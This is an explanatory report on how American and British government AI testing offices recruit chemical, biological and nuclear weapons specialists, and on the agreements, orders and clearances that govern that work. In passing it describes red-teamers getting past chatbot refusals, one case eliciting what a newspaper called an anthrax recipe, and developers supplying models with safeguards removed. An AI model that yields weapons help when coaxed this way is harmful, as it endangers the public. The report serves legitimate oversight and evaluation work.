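# How government AI testers obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons expertise

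## Why government AI testers need weapons specialists

Several governments run small offices that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. One risk they test for is that a model trained on much of the world's scientific writing might help someone with bad intentions get further towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon than they could alone. The offices' engineers can run the model, get past its refusals and count its answers, but few of their staff can tell whether an answer about a weapon is right. So the offices borrow specialists from government laboratories and hire others from biosecurity firms and universities.

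### The state testers

The US government body that evaluates advanced AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, by NIST's account, the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, in its title. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, puts it in charge of unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not nuclear weapons.

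Developers work with CAISI under voluntary agreements. In its May 2026 statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST said that developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations. Outsiders see little of this work. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

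Britain launched its own tester, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It has no regulatory power. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, including weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), whose Porton Down site works on chemical and biological defence, as a partner.

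The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do it. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a ten-member international network on the science of AI testing that includes the EU, Britain and the United States.

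### What the specialist does in a test

A dangerous-capability test is a set of tasks used to find out whether a model could help a person cause grave harm. A model that refuses every request about weapons may still have the knowledge, and a persistent user may extract it, so testers want to examine the model with its safeguards off as well as on.

UK AISI has published a fairly full account of how it builds such tests for hacking and crime. The account leaves out chemistry and biology, which the institute classes as "dual-use science" (science with both beneficial and harmful uses). The institute probably follows much the same order of steps when it builds weapons tests, though outsiders can't check this.

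Testing starts with a threat scenario that describes who the attacker is, what skills and money they have, and where they would get stuck. For cyber attacks, AISI draws up scenarios with security agencies, then defines which abilities a model would need to make each one possible and how much expertise the attacker would need to draw those abilities out. Weapons specialists do the same for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. At this stage, knowing where real programmes and attackers failed matters more than knowing AI, because even a hard question adds nothing to the test if it covers a step that never stops anyone.

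Somebody also has to write the questions. Academic and professional experts supplied those in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a widely used public set with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model from Meta, reports that four open models scored 78.1% to 86.4% on the biology part and 64.6% to 76.5% on chemistry. It describes the subject of the set as "dual-use conceptual knowledge". The set is limited to that kind of knowledge, and it lets the model choose from listed answers, which a person trying to make a weapon would not have.

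*ChemInsight* (2026), a chemistry benchmark with no link to weapons, illustrates a harder style of question. Its 203 main questions, mostly on organic chemistry, take several steps of reasoning and require a written answer. The team also aimed for questions that no search engine or professional chemistry database could answer directly. This last property matters a lot to government testers, because a question that anyone can look up doesn't show what the model adds. But the team set the difficulty to challenge "domain experts", by which it meant chemistry majors at top-ranked universities. A weapons tester who used the same definition would be comparing the model with undergraduates.

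The choice of experts matters most for the expert baseline, the score human specialists get on the test, which the tester compares with the model's score. In *ChemExplain* (2026), another benchmark of ordinary chemistry, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, but one of them scored 94.1% on questions in his own field. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94.0% of the questions, so a majority vote of the panel would have scored about as well as that specialist. A model that scored 85% on such a test would beat the average chemist but do worse than either the panel or the specialist. One person's score is weak evidence, but the chemists' mistakes also suggest gaps in each person's knowledge more than faults in the questions, because on 321 of the 414 questions that two or three chemists missed, they picked different wrong answers. A tester who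 averages the scores of chemists from assorted fields will therefore set the baseline low and may announce too early that a model has passed the experts.

In red-teaming, people deliberately probe a model for harmful help and follow up on promising answers, so they can find risks that the writers of a fixed set of questions didn't think of. The New York Times watched four AI experts at UK AISI coax a chatbot into giving what the newspaper called a step-by-step recipe for anthrax. Their skill with AI got them past the chatbot's refusals, but it takes a microbiologist to tell whether the recipe would work. A red team without one may record a useless recipe as a serious finding, or drop a line of questioning just before it turns serious. For cyber attacks, UK AISI uses teams that combine AI and cyber expertise because it found that automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can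 do for a skilled user.

The written answers then need marking. AISI's test of criminal requests used a language model to sort replies into substantial, unsubstantial and refusal. This takes little effort, but it measures only whether the model complied, which AISI lists as a limitation. A fluent but wrong reply would presumably be classed as substantial. For later studies, AISI plans to mark answers against a rubric written by subject-matter experts. A rubric saves the specialists' time by letting other people do most of the marking, but markers who follow it will catch only the mistakes that its writer foresaw.

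Finally, testers need specialists to interpret the scores. NIST uses the term construct validity for whether a test measures what people claim it measures, and gives the example of claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from a high score in a biology exam that a model can help build a weapon. Governments want to know the uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that measure the effect of AI access on human performance, through randomised controlled trials or similar methods. The method is not yet settled, and CAISSI published the initial public draft of its own guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*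 (2026), only on 24 November 2026. These studies also need volunteers and time, so for many models testers have to rely on a specialist instead to estimate the uplift from the scores and transcripts.

### What a general scientist cannot judge

Weapons specialists are hard to replace with capable chemists or biologists from other specialties. Much of what those scientists lack is tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that people pick up at the bench, from a supervisor or from their own failures. It includes knowing how a preparation should look halfway through and which step a published method leaves out.

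Tacit knowledge makes it harder to estimate how dangerous a model is, as well as to choose who should examine it. Models learn largely from text, so they arguably have little unwritten knowledge to pass on, and high scores on written tests may overstate the threat. But a model can answer follow-up questions, and many accept photographs, so a novice can describe a failed attempt and get a diagnosis, which is much of what a supervisor provides. Reading transcripts won't settle the matter, though someone with laboratory experience can identify where a novice would get stuck and judge whether the model's further answers would solve the problem.

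Testers also need specialists to catch answers that sound right but would fail in practice. Language models sound equally confident whether or not they are correct, and the error that makes an answer fail is often an omission. A general scientist can confirm every stated fact in a handbook and still pass an answer that leaves out the one step the rest depends on.

Testers also need specialists to tell public information from sensitive information. Much of the science behind these weapons is in textbooks, so an alarming answer may add nothing to what any library holds, while a dull one may contain a detail that governments have kept out of print. An engineer who judges answers by how alarming they sound will get both wrong. The test itself can also be sensitive, because a good set of questions with correct answers is effectively a list of the steps that matter. UK AISI says it does not publish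 the full scope of its methods because its work is sensitive.

### Why the three fields differ

Governments hold most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons. American law classifies much of the design information, and the people who understand it work in government laboratories or for the contractors who run them. A university physicist who teaches fission may be unable to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and a weapons scientist who can judge it may not be free to tell an AI engineer. CAISSI's structure reflects this. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists a chemistry and biology team but no nuclear team, and the centre depends on other agencies for nuclear matters, above all the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories that design American warheads.

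The situation in biology is nearly the reverse. The people who know dangerous organisms work in universities, hospitals, public health agencies and drug companies, and a government tester can advertise for them. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* asked for biosecurity experts and for computational and structural biologists. Testers can also buy some of the expertise from companies. Signature Science (2026), an American contractor, has an "AI Biosafety Lead" and designs tests of whether models improve people's biological and chemical laboratory work. But the United States gave up its offensive biological programme in 1969, and Britain had done so earlier, so hardly anyone either tester could hire has worked on a biological weapon. Biologists have to work out how such a weapon might be made from what they know about the organisms and techniques.

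Chemical knowledge falls in between. Universities teach organic synthesis to thousands of students a year and industry employs many of them, so chemists who can write questions about general laboratory skill are easy to find. Far fewer have handled a chemical weapon agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, lets states keep small quantities for purposes such as research on protection, and experience with them is concentrated in defence laboratories like Dstl and among weapons inspectors. A tester may therefore need a defence scientist to write questions about the agents themselves.

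### One harmless question, from draft to verdict

A weapons test has the same structure as this invented example. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would help an untrained cook make chocolates of professional quality. The tester hires a chocolatier, who explains that home cooks can easily melt chocolate but fail at tempering it, which means heating and cooling it so that it sets glossy and firm.

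An engineer drafts a test question asking at what temperature a cook should pour dark chocolate. The chocolatier rejects it because any recipe gives the answer, about 31 to 32 °C. The replacement reads: "A cook's dark chocolates have set dull and soft. The cook has a pan, a bowl and an accurate thermometer. How can the cook rescue the batch?" Ten chocolatiers take the full test of 40 questions and average 24 right answers, or 60%. Before testing the AI model, the tester decides to report it as "at specialist level" if it gets 24 or more.

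The model's answer is to melt the chocolate again to between 45 and 50 °C, let it cool to 32 °C, and pour it at once into clean, dry moulds. A food chemist who has never made chocolates checks the temperatures, finds them all correct, and passes the answer, but the chocolatier fails it because it leaves out a step. Fully melted chocolate has lost the crystals that make it set well, and too few form at 32 °C. The cook has to stir it down to about 27 °C, where crystals form quickly, and then warm it to 31 or 32 °C to melt the unwanted kinds. A cook who follows the model's answer will get dull, soft chocolates again.

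The model answered 23 of the other 39 questions correctly. The tester reports it as being at specialist level if the food chemist's mark brings its score to 24, but not if the chocolatier's mark leaves it at 23.

A marker can just as easily make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer. Another model might tell the cook to stir a little well-set chocolate into the melted batch as it cools to 32 °C. This works because the added chocolate supplies the crystals, but a marker whose rubric requires the dip to 27 °C would mark the answer wrong.

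A careful tester would not base a conclusion on one mark anyway. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the population of similar questions. If the 40 questions are a random sample of that population, 23 right answers (57.5%) have a standard error of √(0.575 × 0.425 / 40), or about 8 percentage points, so the model's accuracy across the population could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 73%. This test therefore cannot distinguish the model's accuracy from the chocolatiers'.

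More questions would narrow that range but would not correct the food chemist's errors, because he is likely to miss the same kind of omission wherever it occurs. Suppose he wrongly passes five of the 40 answers, including this one. The model's score rises from 57.5% to 70%, comfortably above the baseline. With 400 questions, the sampling uncertainty shrinks to about 5 points either way, but if he makes mistakes at the same rate, his grading still inflates the score by 12.5 points, and the inflated score looks more reliable.

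Even a correct score doesn't show uplift, meaning how much the model helps someone beyond what they could do without it. A specialist might know that a freely available source already teaches a step better than the model does. Specialists may also disagree about an answer, and a government tester can't build a weapon to settle the question. Harmless stand-in tasks can test some of the steps, but for the others the tester has only the specialists' judgment.

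## Which government laboratories test what, in the United States and Britain

In the United States, weapons scientists and AI testers work for different departments. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns seventeen national laboratories, and one of its branches, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), runs the nuclear weapons programme. CAISI, which tests AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2024 the two departments set out in writing who would test AI models for what, and that document still helps explain the American arrangement, although much has changed since. UK AISI, by contrast, employs its own virologists and bacteriologists and lists a defence laboratory among its partners.

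### The 2024 agreement, clause by clause

The agreement, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce, has eleven short clauses.

Clause 1 of the agreement sets out what DOE and Commerce each bring. DOE has its laboratories, which then ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, and some experience of testing AI for threats to national security. Commerce has NIST and the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The clause also cites Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden told Commerce to work with DOE on test environments for AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but this probably didn't end the agreement, because clause 2 gives its legal basis as the act of Congress that organised DOE and the acts that govern NIST.

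Clauses 3 and 4 define the scope loosely. The departments can work together on testing open or proprietary models, on guidelines for testing them, and on tools that reduce risk.

Clause 5 divides the testing:

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, DOE also performs tests | DOE performs tests, no department leads |
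| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Neither department has the task |

Nobody formally leads the classified chemical and biological tests. DOE will "perform" them, and Commerce has no part in them. DOE is probably in charge in practice, because its laboratories have the cleared staff and the secure computers. It seems to have cared about this work. DOE's announcement of the agreement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), listed classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks as a key focus and didn't mention nuclear ones, possibly because NNSA already had nuclear tests under way.

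Commerce learns the results of classified tests only through DOE. Under the clause, DOE is to "read in" Commerce staff, or brief them on classified conclusions, if they hold the right clearance and need the information for their work, and if DOE finds the briefing necessary and appropriate. A Commerce official could therefore arrange DOE's access to a model and never learn exactly what the nuclear specialists found. That official may also be the developer's usual government contact, and might have to ask for a fix without being able to explain the flaw.

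Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies on behalf of both departments, so that a developer can deal with one office. DOE can still make its own arrangements, because clause 10 leaves each department free to work with anyone else. NNSA was already testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024.

Laboratory scientists take part "at the direction of DOE or NNSA" and within the contracts under which companies and universities run the laboratories. A tester at Commerce therefore can't assign work directly to a physicist at Los Alamos. The request has to go through DOE's programme offices, which have their own work for her to do. Commerce also has to wait its turn to use DOE's computers. DOE offers information about its supercomputers and, to people with clearances, its classified cloud systems, and promises its "best effort within existing processes" when Commerce asks to use them.

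Under clause 5, DOE will also write the parts of NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risk that deal with CBRN threats. Commerce will put foreign governments and outside evaluators in touch with DOE, which could help an allied tester such as UK AISI reach American specialists.

Clause 6 of the agreement appoints Helena Fu, who ran DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, and Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's director, as coordinators for their respective sides. They were to meet at least once a year and talk regularly about red-teaming and national security.

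Under clause 8, the departments mark sensitive information before they share it, and their lawyers negotiate a separate agreement whenever the departments need to exchange proprietary information. An unreleased AI model is highly proprietary, so even a test that both departments want could be delayed by those negotiations. Under clause 9, the departments intended to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing, but DOE announced it on 30 October 2024, 69 days after the last signature. Clause 11 leaves each department to protect its own technology.

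Under clause 10, the agreement creates no legal obligations and transfers no money, and each department pays its own costs. If a laboratory scientist spends a month writing questions for a biology test, DOE has to pay for her time from a budget that Congress gave it for other work. The agreement also doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a deadline for any of them.

### Biden's instruction to DOE and what replaced it

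In October 2024, President Biden formalized by order DOE's role in assessing nuclear risks from AI, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. It was addressed to the secretaries of commerce and energy, among others. According to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the AI Safety Institute would test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others, and DOE would assess nuclear risks.

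According to DOE's summary of its tasks, reprinted in CleanTechnica (2024), NNSA was to lead the testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk "on behalf of the U.S. government" and coordinate chemical and biological assessments across government. DOE's agreement with Commerce, however, has DOE perform chemical and biological tests but does not give it a coordinating role.

NNSA also had 120 days to build the capability for "rapid systematic testing" of models' nuclear and radiological risks, together with the AI Safety Institute and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. That deadline passed on 21 February 2025, a month into Trump's second term. According to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security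 Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, the capability had to include classified and unclassified testing, red-teaming, and a secure way to transfer models to the testers. DOE also had to report to the president every year on the nuclear and radiological risks of AI, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter. The report would have made one department regularly present its findings to someone with the power to act on them, and the agreement with Commerce contains nothing like it.

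None of these instructions stands. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which a single sentence rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The replacement contains several tasks for the Secretary of Energy, but they are of another kind:

- With other agencies, DOE will draw up a plan for more government computing power, including a test range for AI in national security.
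- It will help willing companies protect their models from theft and copying, perhaps with joint red-team exercises and help in vetting staff.
- It will apply AI to national security missions through the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme for using AI in science.
- It will set up exchanges of data and models with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Most of this document is about getting AI into government use and keeping it secure. The words "nuclear", "chemical" and "biological" do not appear in the public text. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary or the Health Secretary, both of whom Biden had included.

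DOE no longer has a public instruction from the president to lead tests of whether a chatbot could help with a nuclear weapon, or to report on them every year. The White House may still care about this risk. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due in early September 2026, that could plausibly include instructions for such tests. The memorandum leaves each agency's legal powers unchanged, and NNSA had begun testing before Biden's order.

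### Whether the agreement with Commerce still stands

The agreement between the two departments matters more now that NSM-25 is gone. It runs for five years from the last signature, on 22 August 2024, and so expires in August 2029. The departments can end it earlier by mutual written consent, and either can leave on 30 days' notice. Neither has to tell the public, so the text alone is not enough to establish that the agreement is still in force.

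Trump withdrew guidance "associated" with NSM-25 without defining the word, but the withdrawal probably doesn't cover the departments' agreement, which is two months older than NSM-25 and has its own basis in statute. The departments also seem to be dividing the work much as they agreed to, since CAISI's official description still includes chemical and biological tests but not nuclear ones.

The agreement is not binding, though, so DOE could stay in it until 2029 without lending any scientists. The hours of laboratory time DOE spends testing models would be a better sign of whether the agreement is working than the fact that it is in force, but the agreement doesn't require either department to publish them.

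### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a standing group for the agencies involved, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute chaired it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), the first members were:

- DOE and ten of its national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.
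- The Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA.
- The Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency.
- The National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research.

The ten laboratories have quite different expertise. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear warheads, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts. Oak Ridge, Savannah River, Idaho and Pacific Northwest have decades of experience with nuclear materials or reactors. Argonne, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley do mostly open science. The seven laboratories outside the taskforce work largely on subjects such as particle physics, fusion and energy technology. Livermore and Los Alamos also do a good deal of biology, so a laboratory's role in the weapons programme is a poor guide to which questions it can answer.

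The announcement named no military laboratory for chemical or biological defence. The Pentagon's two named members are an AI office and an intelligence agency, and neither has people who handle nerve agents. The national laboratories may supply some of that expertise. The Pentagon may also bring in its defence scientists without naming them, since the list of its delegation may not be complete.

The members were to develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Much less is public about what they have done since, and NIST's notices about the taskforce don't describe any test the taskforce has written or any model it has examined. In May 2026 NIST updated its version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, to report that the taskforce had kept growing and now included participants from more than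 10 agencies. The update didn't name the newcomers or make clear whether NIST was counting whole departments or the offices inside them, so the growth is hard to measure.

It is also uncertain whether the taskforce has carried on as before. When the institute set up TRAINS, it presented the group as a way of carrying out NSM-25. Trump rescinded NSM-25 a month after NIST's update, which is the clearest public evidence that the taskforce was active. A taskforce of this kind doesn't need a presidential memorandum to meet, but its members may find it harder to justify the time without one.

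### The agreements, order and framework of 2026

In May 2026 the outlook for shared testing was good. On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government testers examine models before and after release. The agreements, renegotiated from earlier partnerships, are useful to weapons specialists because they support testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from across government to take part and give feedback through TRAINS. A cleared scientist from a national laboratory could in principle question an unreleased model on a secure system, under a contract that Commerce had negotiated. This is roughly what the 2024 agreement was meant to allow.

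Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on government technology, reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, which leaves open whether any has taken place. NIST also didn't name DOE or any of the laboratories.

White House officials soon told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story from June 2026. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone cancelled the agreements themselves.

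Trump signed the order on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains how it works. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how good models are at cyber attack and defence. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models.

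The order's threshold depends only on cyber ability. If a company built a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at guiding a novice through laboratory work with a pathogen, the NSA would have no reason to designate it, and the government would not get the 30 days of access. The company could still offer the model to CAISI under a voluntary agreement, and biologists could test it there. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once, so the strongest at biology will often be among the strongest at hacking too. A specialised biological model is more likely to be an exception.

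Officials finished the voluntary framework for these reviews in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

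*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), The Blaze's summary of Axios reporting on leaked details, describes a classified process that covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the underlying files, and exempts open ones. If that is right, the exemption matters more for weapons than the summary suggests, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. But The Blaze is an opinionated outlet, and its account relies on what three anonymous people told Axios. No public document shows whether the framework includes chemical, biological or nuclear tests, or whether DOE's laboratories have any part in it.

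### A tester without a director

The centre that was supposed to connect all these bodies lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, the Associated Press reported. The job matters to the laboratories because the institute's director was Commerce's coordinator under the 2024 agreement, and whoever negotiates with DOE for a scientist's time needs enough standing to be taken seriously.

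According to the Journal, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop releasing its assessments of models while they put the June order into effect. Staff continued testing models and coordinating with other agencies internally. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISSI still published its draft guidance on uplift studies in late November, but that guidance covers methods rather than the performance of particular models.

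The Journal's sources disagreed about what was happening. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies were trying to take control of model testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worried that heavy-handed testing, whoever ran it, would slow the industry.

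The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The halt in publishing has a more immediate effect on the chemists and biologists whose judgement goes into the assessments. Nobody outside government can now check whether the centre's conclusions follow from what its specialists found, and outside scientists cannot catch bad questions because they never see them.

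### How Britain arranges it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much of its weapons-related testing with its own staff. According to its job advertisement *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, open to applicants until September 2026, its Chem Bio team includes virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy, machine learning researchers and software engineers. The institute expected the team's tests to grow "hugely" in range and complexity over the following twelve months.

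The virologist will work alongside the engineers on a test from beginning to end. The duties include turning a vague worry about biology into something measurable, choosing the scoring rubrics, arranging expert review, and judging whether a model's output is scientifically meaningful or merely sounds plausible. A general scientist handles that last duty badly. According to the advertisement, the virologist should have deep knowledge of pathogens and an understanding of tacit knowledge and "real-world bottlenecks", but does not need to be a machine learning researcher.

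The team also uses outsiders. A second advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, is for someone to examine specialised models, such as those that design proteins. It lists published experiments, expert review and, "where appropriate", collaborations with outside laboratories as ways to find out whether a design that looks good on a computer works in a test tube. The institute would presumably limit such experiments to harmless substitutes, but the advertisement doesn't cover this.

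The links with defence science are less clear. UK AISI lists Dstl as a partner, but it isn't clear from the list whether Dstl's chemists write questions, mark answers, run their own tests of models or just attend meetings. The two advertisements are weaker evidence. They mention Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the Department of Health and Social Care and the UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks and other health threats, only as places where a strong candidate might have worked. Someone who moves from Dstl to UK AISI brings knowledge and contacts that may be very useful, but hiring that person isn't an agreement between the two organisations.

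The advertisements contain hints of closer contact. They say that the team works with "other technical and policy teams across government" and plans to deal more with the security services. They also list secondment, in which an employee of one organisation works temporarily for another, as one way to join the institute. A Porton Down chemist could spend a year on secondment writing tests in London and then go back, though the advertisements don't say whether anyone has done so.

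Successful applicants need a high level of British security vetting, so UK AISI evidently expects its chemical and biological staff to see classified material. Under the American agreement, however, DOE is responsible for the classified tests, and Commerce staff learn the conclusions if DOE agrees to brief them.

The biggest gap in the public description of the British arrangement is nuclear weapons. The team's name and both of its advertisements cover only chemistry and biology. Britain's equivalent of Los Alamos is the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which the Ministry of Defence owns. Its physicists would be the natural people to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons, but neither the advertisements nor the research agenda's mention of Dstl shows that UK AISI consults them. UK AISI might also rely on the Americans to avoid duplicating work, though this is only a guess. The 2024 agreement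 has Commerce put foreign governments in touch with DOE, and Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958.

### The two systems compared

The United States and Britain differ in who employs the specialists, who obtains the model and who is responsible for the findings. The table, which is based on public documents, omits nuclear testing in Britain because those documents don't cover it.

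| | United States, nuclear | United States, chemical and biological | Britain, chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of the specialist | The contractor that runs the laboratory | CAISSI for its own team, contractors for laboratory scientists | UK AISI |
| Who obtains the model | Commerce for both departments, or NNSA directly | Commerce | UK AISI |
| Who answers for the finding | DOE | CAISSI for unclassified tests, DOE for classified ones | UK AISI |

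The British arrangement is simpler. Specialists work for the tester full time, so they can shape a test from the start. Laboratory scientists in the American system are more likely to join after the questions have been chosen, when it is harder to correct a test that covers a step that was never an obstacle to making a weapon. A virologist in London can also object to a colleague's interpretation of the scores on the day it is written, without sending a request through a programme office.

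Specialists who leave their laboratories to join a testing institute gradually fall behind in their fields. A virologist who spends five years evaluating chatbots does no laboratory work in that time, whereas a Los Alamos physicist who marks answers for a month then returns to weapons work and stays current. UK AISI asks staff to work at least nine days a fortnight, which makes it hard to do both jobs, so people who want to keep their own laboratories will have to help as outside partners. A small team also cannot employ an expert on every pathogen and every family of chemical agents, so the institute will need outside expertise however well it recruits.

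UK AISI and CAISI both get access to some models before release, but that doesn't show whether they receive a copy of the model or send questions to one on the company's computers. Classified testing requires installing a copy on a classified system, because those systems are cut off from the ordinary internet. A company that agrees to this can no longer watch how testers use its model or fix it when it breaks, and it has to trust the government to guard a model worth a great deal of money. These concerns probably explain why Biden's memorandum dealt with the secure transfer of models as well as with the tests.

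It is also unclear who in Washington would combine the separate findings. CAISI's biologists might test a new model and conclude that it gives a novice little help, because its answers contain nothing beyond a good textbook. Scientists at a national laboratory might run classified tests on the same model and conclude the opposite, because they know of an old weapons programme that got stuck at exactly the point where the model is helpful. The 2024 agreement lets them tell CAISI staff who have clearances and a need to know, but it has no procedure for deciding which conclusion the government should act on. In Britain the same disagreement could arise within one team, or between UK AISI and Dstl, but one institute would have to write the advice that reaches ministers.

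## Security clearances and classified nuclear information

Suppose a physicist at a national laboratory finds that an AI model has answered a question about nuclear weapons too well. Much of what she knows about weapon design is secret by law, so she can't simply phone the engineer at the Commerce Department who runs the government's AI tests. Whether she can share it with him depends on his clearance, whether his job requires the information, and which room and computer they use.

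### The American clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Most American agencies use two main levels, Secret and Top Secret. DOE has its own system, in which an L clearance is equivalent to Secret and a Q clearance to Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs (2018), a recruitment site for people with clearances.

Department of Energy (DOE) clearances do not correspond exactly to other agencies' clearances when the information concerns nuclear weapons. An L clearance is enough to read an ordinary Secret document, but reading a Secret document about weapon design requires a Q clearance. A Commerce Department official with a Top Secret clearance would generally need a DOE clearance as well to read the weapon design document.

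Applicants for any of these clearances fill in a long questionnaire about their lives. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security* lists the checks that may follow: a fingerprint check, a credit search, a records check, and interviews to verify the applicant's character, loyalty, homes, jobs and education. Investigators rely mostly on records for Secret or L clearances, but for Top Secret or Q they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials called adjudicators then weigh the results and decide whether to grant the clearance.

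The table gives recent processing times, from the start of the paperwork to the decision. The government-wide figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting. ClearanceJobs reported the figures for Pentagon contractors. Those for DOE contractors, who include most laboratory scientists, come from slides in the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee in which agencies and contractors discuss security rules.

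| Applicants | Cases counted | Secret or L | Top Secret or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security positions across government, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Pentagon contractors, 2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |
| DOE contractors, 2025 | Fastest 90% | 93 to 110 days (several months) | 153 and 187 days (two months) |

The "fastest 90%" method leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which can take a very long time, so the rows don't show that the Pentagon is slower than DOE. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has also reported that the government's data on clearance times aren't reliable enough for proper oversight.

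The downward trend in processing times is clearer than their exact length. The government-wide figure for Top Secret positions fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148, which is still almost twice the target of 75. For Pentagon contractors, a Top Secret clearance takes 243 days. The slowest stage is now the decision, which takes adjudicators 126 days, compared with 97 for the investigation. This is partly because investigators worked through their own backlog and passed a large number of finished cases to the adjudicators.

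An official told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The main obstacle for government testers is the time a clearance takes. The executive order of June 2026 gives the government at most 30 days with a new model before wider release, so a tester who applies for a specialist's clearance only when the model arrives will get it months too late.

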